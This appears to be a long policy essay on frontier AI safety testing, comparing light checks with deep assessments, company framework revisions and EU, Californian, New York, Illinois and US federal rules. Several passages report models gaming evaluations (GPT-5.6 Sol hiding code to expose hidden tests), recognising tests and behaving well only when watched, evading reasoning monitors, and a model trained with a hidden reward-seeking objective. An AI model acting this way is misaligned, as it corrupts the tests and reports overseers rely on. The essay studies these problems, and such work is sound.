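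A second arrangement is a deep report at regular intervals with short updates in between. Anthropic now comes closest to this, with its Risk Reports and system cards. Brundage and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for audits, with automated checks between periodic reviews. In the introduction to its framework, OpenAI calls for "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests, but the framework's rules on testing don't state how often these should happen. The European Union's code for AI developers also allows light-touch evaluations between fuller ones.

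Assessors could also choose some models at random for a deep assessment, including models that had passed the light check. This would let them estimate how many dangerous models the light check passes, which they couldn't do if they examined only the models it flags.

Random selection is much better at finding a common failure than a rare one. Suppose 20 models pass the light check in a year and assessors pick two at random. If one of the 20 is dangerous, they have a 10% chance of picking it. If five are dangerous, they have about a 45% chance of picking at least one. A sample this small would probably miss a single dangerous model, but if a quarter of the models that passed each year were dangerous, it would probably reveal the light check's failure within a few years.

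Unannounced assessments are meant to stop a developer from making its systems look safer just before evaluators arrive, for example by restricting its agents' permissions that week. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but prefer continuous access. Evaluators can test a publicly available model without telling its developer. To inspect internal systems without notice, they would need a standing access agreement, which would take much of the same preparation as continuous assessment.

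### Developers set their own triggers

The main objection to the tiered approach is that the companies decide what triggers a deep assessment and can change those triggers. Zhu measured how much of this change a reader could detect. The study collected twelve developers' published safety frameworks and any explanations they had published for their revisions. It then followed individual commitments from one version to the next, across twelve revisions by seven companies.

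A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, its trigger or threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions in the study. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies' explanations clearly identified 140 of them and failed to identify 118 even in general terms. The remaining 134 fell in between, where a company mentioned the type of commitment but not what had happened to it. So companies left out 30% of changes completely, or 64% if the vague mentions also count as undisclosed. For triggers and thresholds, the corresponding figures were 18% and 60%.

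Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. These examples show how differently companies account for changes to triggers and thresholds.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | Announced the new schedule but not the end of the fourfold trigger |
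| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | AI progress speeding up substantially from "historical rates" | Described its definitions as "sharpened" |
| Meta | No external release of a model that reaches "high" risk | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated the change in its changelog |
| Naver | Quarterly evaluation, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | An assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards | Announced that it was replacing its performance criterion |
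| xAI | A rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a benchmark called MASK | A general judgement of whether each risk is acceptable | None |

Zhu also found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They omitted the two entirely at nearly the same rates, 33% and 30%. The difference comes from vague mentions, and the coders disagreed most about whether a mention was vague or clear. It is therefore safer to conclude that companies describe weakenings less precisely than to conclude that they hide them.

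The coding has other limits. Claude models did the first round under Zhu's direction and also carried out the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had left out fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader share that were hard to identify fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes are hard to identify is therefore more reliable than the exact share that companies never mention.

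Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the study doesn't show that any company moved a trigger to spare a particular model from a deep assessment. Some of the changes may have been improvements. Anthropic had good reason to doubt a trigger based on computing power, and Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened in its revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. But under the tiered approach, when a company doesn't assess a model deeply, outsiders are supposed to infer that the model didn't set off a trigger. They can't infer this if they don't know what the trigger was at the time.

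Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic's redline of the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy marked all five material changes, while its written explanations did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.

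Even a perfect list of changes would leave out decisions that a company makes without changing its written rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already decline a deep dive, so OpenAI can avoid one without changing a trigger. OpenAI has promised to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying major models, which would let readers question such a decision, but it has reserved the right to redact or summarise them.

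## How laws and government agreements combine the forms

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The developer still writes its own triggers for deeper testing, but they are now legally enforceable. The European Union goes further by setting rules for when developers should test lightly and when they must carry out a full assessment. New York and Illinois have largely followed California, though Illinois also requires an annual audit. The US federal government relies on voluntary tests.

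### Light tests and full assessments in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives these companies one way to meet the duties. A company can decline to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Companies have another year to make models released before August 2025 comply.

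Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the Code runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. It chooses the trigger points for these tests, which might be a set amount of time passing, a certain amount of training compute, or the model getting new tools or new users. It has to justify these trigger points in a framework that it gives to the European AI Office without redactions. Light tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. But the company has to assess the model more broadly or deeply if test results, serious incidents or monitoring after release give it cause for concern.

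The company must also do a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, even if the light tests turned up nothing alarming. It first identifies the risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable, with a safety margin for things like abilities the testers failed to draw out. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

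The tests in a full assessment must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests, while Apollo Research had three days for its work on Astra. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with "adequate" access. Researchers have proposed defined levels of access. A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, companies may use that exception often.

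The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### What the AI Office receives

A company has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the day its model goes on the market. The report contains the company's test results, safeguards and reasons for judging the risks acceptable. It also has to include the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found none of this in the three public reports they examined in 2025, so the AI Office should be able to judge tests that other readers can't.

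The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. It publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary may leave out sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model, and it may not see all the evidence before customers start using it. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its justification. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, much as it does under a voluntary framework, but a regulator can examine the decision afterwards.

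A company has to update the report when it has good reason to think its justification no longer holds. The cause could be further training, a new tool, a serious incident or a better test that reveals a mistake. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it has to finish the new assessment and updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

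### Relief for models that are no more dangerous

A company can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it already knows well. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The new model must score no higher than the older one, apart from negligible differences, on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill in question. The company must also have no reason to expect a new way for the model to cause harm or any other material increase in the risk.

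This is close to the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it has legal consequences. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside evaluators for hacking but not for biological weapons. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. It still has to send the AI Office a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

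The relief is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, provided that light benchmarks can detect a rise in danger. It is weaker in its treatment of older models, which may never have been fully assessed. This should matter little for new flagship models, which are far more capable than anything on sale in early 2025. If the older model turns out not to have been a safe comparison, the company has up to six months to respond, and it can keep selling the newer model during that time without having done the work it skipped.

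### California's release reports and internal summaries

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies mainly on published reports. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

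Under SB 53, smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory for the leading companies.

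SB 53 uses the amount of computing power used in training to determine which new models count as frontier models, so developers can no longer decide this for themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Developers still use criteria in their own frameworks to decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a report.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests, and a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part. The required summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A developer wouldn't have to mention worse handling of conversations about self-harm, which Simula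 found in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to list every change, so omissions like those Zhu found could continue. The EU Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but the company sends the full version to the AI Office and may publish only a summary.

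SB 53 covers internal deployment more directly than it covers testing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can learn about a model before any customer has seen it, whereas the AI Office gets a Model Report only when the model goes on sale. But the developer writes the summary, SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to check it, and it is exempt from public records requests.

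Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. A penalty this small probably matters less to a leading company than a public finding that it broke the law.

### A minor update and a major new model

Suppose a large developer sells a model that has been through the EU's full assessment, then fine-tunes it to write better spreadsheet formulas. Under the EU Code, the developer runs automated tests at the trigger point it has set for updates. The scores for general ability and dangerous skills stay the same, and the model has no new tools. The reasons in the Model Report still hold, so the developer can release the update without another full assessment. Under SB 53, the developer checks whether the modification is substantial by the criteria in its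 own framework, and if it isn't, the developer doesn't have to publish anything.

The answer could change if the same update let the model operate a computer. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can undermine the earlier justification. If the update did undermine it, the developer would have to complete a new full assessment before release, though it could reuse the parts that still applied. In California, the need for a report would again depend on the developer's criteria. If these were based only on training compute, the developer might release the update without one.

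Suppose the developer trains a new flagship model with 10²⁷ operations. Under the Code, it might run light tests each time the training compute doubles. If the model's hacking scores jump halfway through training, the developer has to examine it more closely then. Before release, the developer does the full assessment, brings in outside evaluators for each risk that has risen, and prepares a Model Report for the AI Office.

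Under SB 53, a developer publishes a system card with summaries of its own assessments on the day it releases a model. If its staff used the model for six months before release and the developer assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, the Office of Emergency Services should already have received a summary of that assessment.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats one of California's legislative findings almost word for word. The resemblance is deliberate, because Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

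New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The department can consider further reporting requirements. This may be the most important addition, because the department could ask for the kind of detail in the STREAM standard without a new law.

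The first version of the New York bill also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois then became the first state to require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

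The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that auditors read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

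This audit gives the auditor deep access for a narrow purpose. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer could get a good result by following a weak framework exactly. But the auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, which a reader of the system card might never notice.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. People disagree about how much of an audit the public should see, but in Illinois even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

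### Voluntary testing by the federal government

CAISI's May 2026 agreements are voluntary, and so is testing under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Under the order, national security agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then requests up to 30 days of access to the model before "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms, get it.

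This is a tiered system in which the developer doesn't set the trigger, so a company can't exempt its model by rewriting a policy. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, and a model dangerous only in biology wouldn't reach it. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard because they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, so outsiders could catch technical errors without learning classified details.

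*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had finished its testing framework by the order's deadline. Officials were still discussing the next steps.

The White House accord of September 2026 adds an outside auditor to these voluntary arrangements. Companies have only promised to undergo this audit, whereas Illinois law requires one.

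| Regime | Routine report | Deep assessment | Trigger | Recipient | Public or confidential | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model Report, with updates | Full assessment, usually with outside evaluators | Market placement; material changes; light-test results | AI Office | Report confidential; public summary where necessary | Commission can enforce the AI Act, including through recalls |
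| California SB 53 | Transparency report; internal-use summaries | No required method; developer follows its own framework | Release or substantial modification; every three months for internal use | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Release report public; internal summaries confidential | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Transparency report; disclosure statement | No outside audit | Release; every two years for the statement | Public; Department of Financial Services | Transparency report public | Civil fines, lower than first proposed |
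| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report; internal-use summaries | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Release; every three months for internal use; every year for the audit | Public; state emergency agency; attorney general | Release report and redacted audit public; internal summaries confidential | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| CAISI agreements | None | Government testing | Agreement with the developer | CAISI | Some results published | None |
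| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Government access for up to 30 days | Classified score | National security agencies | Benchmark and threshold classified | None |

### When an incident counts

The laws also require developers to report serious incidents, which can prompt a deeper investigation. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must later explain the root cause, but it can do that analysis itself, without the independent researchers METR wants. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify, if it involved a model the Code covers.

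California's definition is much narrower. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents evaded monitoring, but that would count only if they used deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours but kept California's definition, so a developer that concludes a break-in falls outside that definition does not have to report it.

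## Whether a cheap test can tell when a costly one is needed

OpenAI's automated tests, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the EU's lighter-touch evaluations save expert time only if they flag the right models. A light check can fail by passing a model that needed a deep assessment or by flagging one that didn't. Doctors measure the same errors in screening tests with sensitivity and specificity, which work equally well here. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models, meaning those past a capability threshold, that the check flags. Specificity is the share of other models that it passes.

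### An example with invented numbers

Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and 3 of them are dangerous. A light check takes 2 expert-days and a deep assessment takes 40. Assume the deep assessment is never wrong, although a real one could be.

With 90% sensitivity, the light check flags 2.7 of the 3 dangerous models on average. With 80% specificity, it also flags 3.4 of the other 17. Experts therefore assess 6.1 models deeply, which takes 244 days, and the light checks take another 40. The total is 284 days, compared with 800 for assessing every model deeply, but developers miss 0.3 dangerous models a year, or about one every three years.

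If sensitivity falls to 50%, the check flags only 1.5 of the dangerous models a year, and the number it misses rises to 1.5. Experts then have less to do, so the time required falls to 236 days. A manager who tracked only the time spent would think the scheme had improved.

Developers could estimate how many dangerous models the check misses by also giving a deep assessment to one in five of the models it passes, then multiplying the number of dangerous models in that sample by five. At 50% sensitivity, these extra assessments would add about 121 days. The estimate would be rough because the sample would include only about three models each year.

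| Scheme | Models assessed deeply | Expert-days | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep assessment of every model | 20 | 800 | 0 |
| Light check, 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 6.1 | 284 | 0.3 |
| Light check, 50% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 4.9 | 236 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus one in five of the models that passed | 7.9 | 357 | 1.2 |
| Light check that flags every model | 20 | 840 | 0 |

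In the bottom row, specificity has fallen to zero. Developers run the light checks and then do all the deep work anyway, so dropping the light checks would save them 40 days.

If a check fails because of something that new models have in common, it will probably miss several of them in the same year, which the averages don't show. The averages also leave out the mistakes experts make in real deep assessments. If experts overlooked one in five of the dangerous models they examined, the first light-check scheme would miss 0.84 models a year instead of 0.3.

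Nobody appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of a real light check for frontier models. The available evidence is about particular ways these tests go wrong.

### Tests that run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the top for it to tell them apart. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

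The test separated Sol from Astra very well, but it could barely separate the two Astras except by how much time and money they used. Each run was cheap, costing less than an hour of an expert's time, but the test first took five months to build and stopped being useful before the end of the year.

The effect of saturation on a screening scheme depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a fixed score, every new model reaches it and the scheme ends up in the bottom row of the table. If the trigger is an improvement over an earlier model, the effect is the opposite and more dangerous. Two models that both score 100% look equally capable, so the newer one passes without further testing, however much better it is at things the test doesn't measure. The Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments and the EU's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models both use this kind of comparison.

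METR's time horizons are losing precision for the same reason. METR times people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could estimate only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, with a best estimate of 12. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

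The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A company that had set a trigger in hours would have found some models closer to it and others further away, even though the models hadn't changed.

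In November 2026 METR published an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

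These tasks give models some room to score higher again. But METR researchers had to score the evaluation designs themselves, and a test that needs expert graders is no longer very easy to run. The abilities that are easiest to test are those where software can check the answer, and models have also improved most at these.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Saturation occurs when tests are too easy, but a model can also score too low because the testers used poor prompts, too few tools or too little computing power. AISI had already seen this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI describes its results on Zero Energy as minimum estimates of ability.

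The risk of missing an ability is greatest when a company keeps a check cheap by repeating it unchanged on every model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. It found that prompts that drew out this ability very well in one model could leave another performing near chance. A tester who reused those prompts would have concluded that the second model lacked the ability.

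METR avoids some of this by adapting its setup to each model on a small set of practice tasks before running the real ones. It then makes six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all, checks whether the model had enough tokens, and has several people review suspicious runs. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. It doesn't manage this for every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. The invented example leaves out a trade-off, which is that a developer can usually make a light check more sensitive by putting more resources into it.

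### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

More effort doesn't always help. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the time-horizon tasks before OpenAI released it, and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

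METR could treat these attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

All three ways of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated have problems. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

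If a company had promised a deep assessment of any model with a horizon above 24 hours, Sol would not have needed one under METR's standard method but would have needed one under either of the others, even though the model and the runs were the same. A company could therefore avoid the assessment by choosing the scoring rule afterwards. Developers who follow STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, state whether they fixed their interpretation in advance. This case is a good reason to have developers also state whether they decided in advance how to score cheating.

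METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is a weak guide to models that depart from it, and it is most important for a trigger to catch those models.

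### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can raise a model's score, and evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that frontier models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another language model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation. That figure leaves out any transcripts in which the model recognised the test but didn't mention it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of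 evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

Another method is to show a model transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and ask it which are which. Li and colleagues found that the results depend partly on which model produced the ordinary transcripts. This choice explained 11.25% of the variation in their measurements and could change the models' ranking. Figures from different studies or system cards are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used the same transcripts.

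It is easier to establish whether models are getting better at recognizing alignment tests than how good they are at it. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

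It is less clear whether this recognition changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The studies looked at different models and behaviour, so both may be right. Training can also make the effect harder to judge. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to scheme less, its covert behaviour fell but its awareness of its situation rose. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

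A model's ability to recognize tests is a much bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests. A model that recognizes a biology test still scores well unless it also holds back, and there is little evidence that frontier models do this unprompted. thezvi raised the possibility when GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, but he said it was mostly a general worry, and small drops also happen by chance. Recognizing a capability test can even raise the score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was being tested on the benchmark BrowseComp and used the reasoning ability under test to get around it.

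A model can pass an alignment test by behaving well only when it thinks it is being watched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It's hard to use such a test to decide when to investigate further, because both a bad result and a very good one could be reasons to do so.

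### When the cheap test overstates the danger

Cheap tests can also overstate risk. By mid-2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which suggested that they might help beginners make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory.

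Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks, using harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

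The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

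Hong and colleagues suggest why the models helped less than benchmark scores had led people to expect. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

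The trial isn't strong enough to show that the benchmark result was a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Unlike the deep test in the invented example, which was assumed never to err, this eight-week trial could easily have missed a real effect.

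The trial was also narrow. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. A real attempt could also be easier in some ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models and couldn't study outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial shows that benchmarks may exaggerate how much a model can help a beginner, but not by how much they do so for a current model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

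Software benchmarks overstate practical ability too. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of the code fixes by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Yet even METR's lowest estimate of the 50% horizon for Sol, an older model, was 11.3 hours, meaning that Sol would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person that long.

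In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task agents can complete with 80% reliability are 33 times what OpenAI's agents manage on real work and 41 times what Google's do. The gap is probably real but smaller. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability index. METR's human times also come from people new to a task, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. With a tenfold difference, the gap would be about three- or fourfold.

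A screening test that overstates danger is usually better than one that understates it. In the invented example, a false alarm takes up 40 expert-days, while a miss could mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. But a test that overstates one danger may still understate another.

### What would settle it

Measuring a light check's sensitivity requires comparing its results with deep assessments of the same models, including models that passed the check. Such comparisons are rare. In one case, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's AI progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic put the figure at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The system card's figure was close to METR's, and METR attributed the difference to newer models that it had included.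 But METR used Anthropic's benchmark index for this estimate, so any fault in the index would affect both numbers.

METR (2026) had also run a lighter check on a related question in September, using five tasks and 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5. It wrote that the check was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, nobody can later score the result as right or wrong.

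Developers could start by recording, for every model, the trigger and scoring rule they chose in advance, the result of the light test, and the findings of any deep assessment. They would need to keep separate records for each danger, since a light test that works for hacking may not work for biology.

It would take a long time to learn how reliably a light check flags dangerous models. Suppose assessors examine every release deeply, find ten dangerous models, and then count how many the light check had flagged. A check with 90% sensitivity would have caught at least nine of them about 74% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity only about 1% of the time, so ten models would usually be enough to tell the two apart. But at three dangerous models a year, finding ten takes more than three years, and few current benchmarks will still be useful by then.

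Researchers could evaluate the light check faster by making the dangerous models themselves. They could train some models to have a known ability and hide it, mix them with ordinary ones, and see which the check flags. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes related work on a model whose use of type hints, optional labels in program code, can reveal that it has recognised a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention this. But a model trained to hide something may do it differently from one that picked up the habit by itself, so a check that catches the first could still miss the second.

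## What deeper access finds that ordinary tests and reports miss

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested investigators by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores in general.

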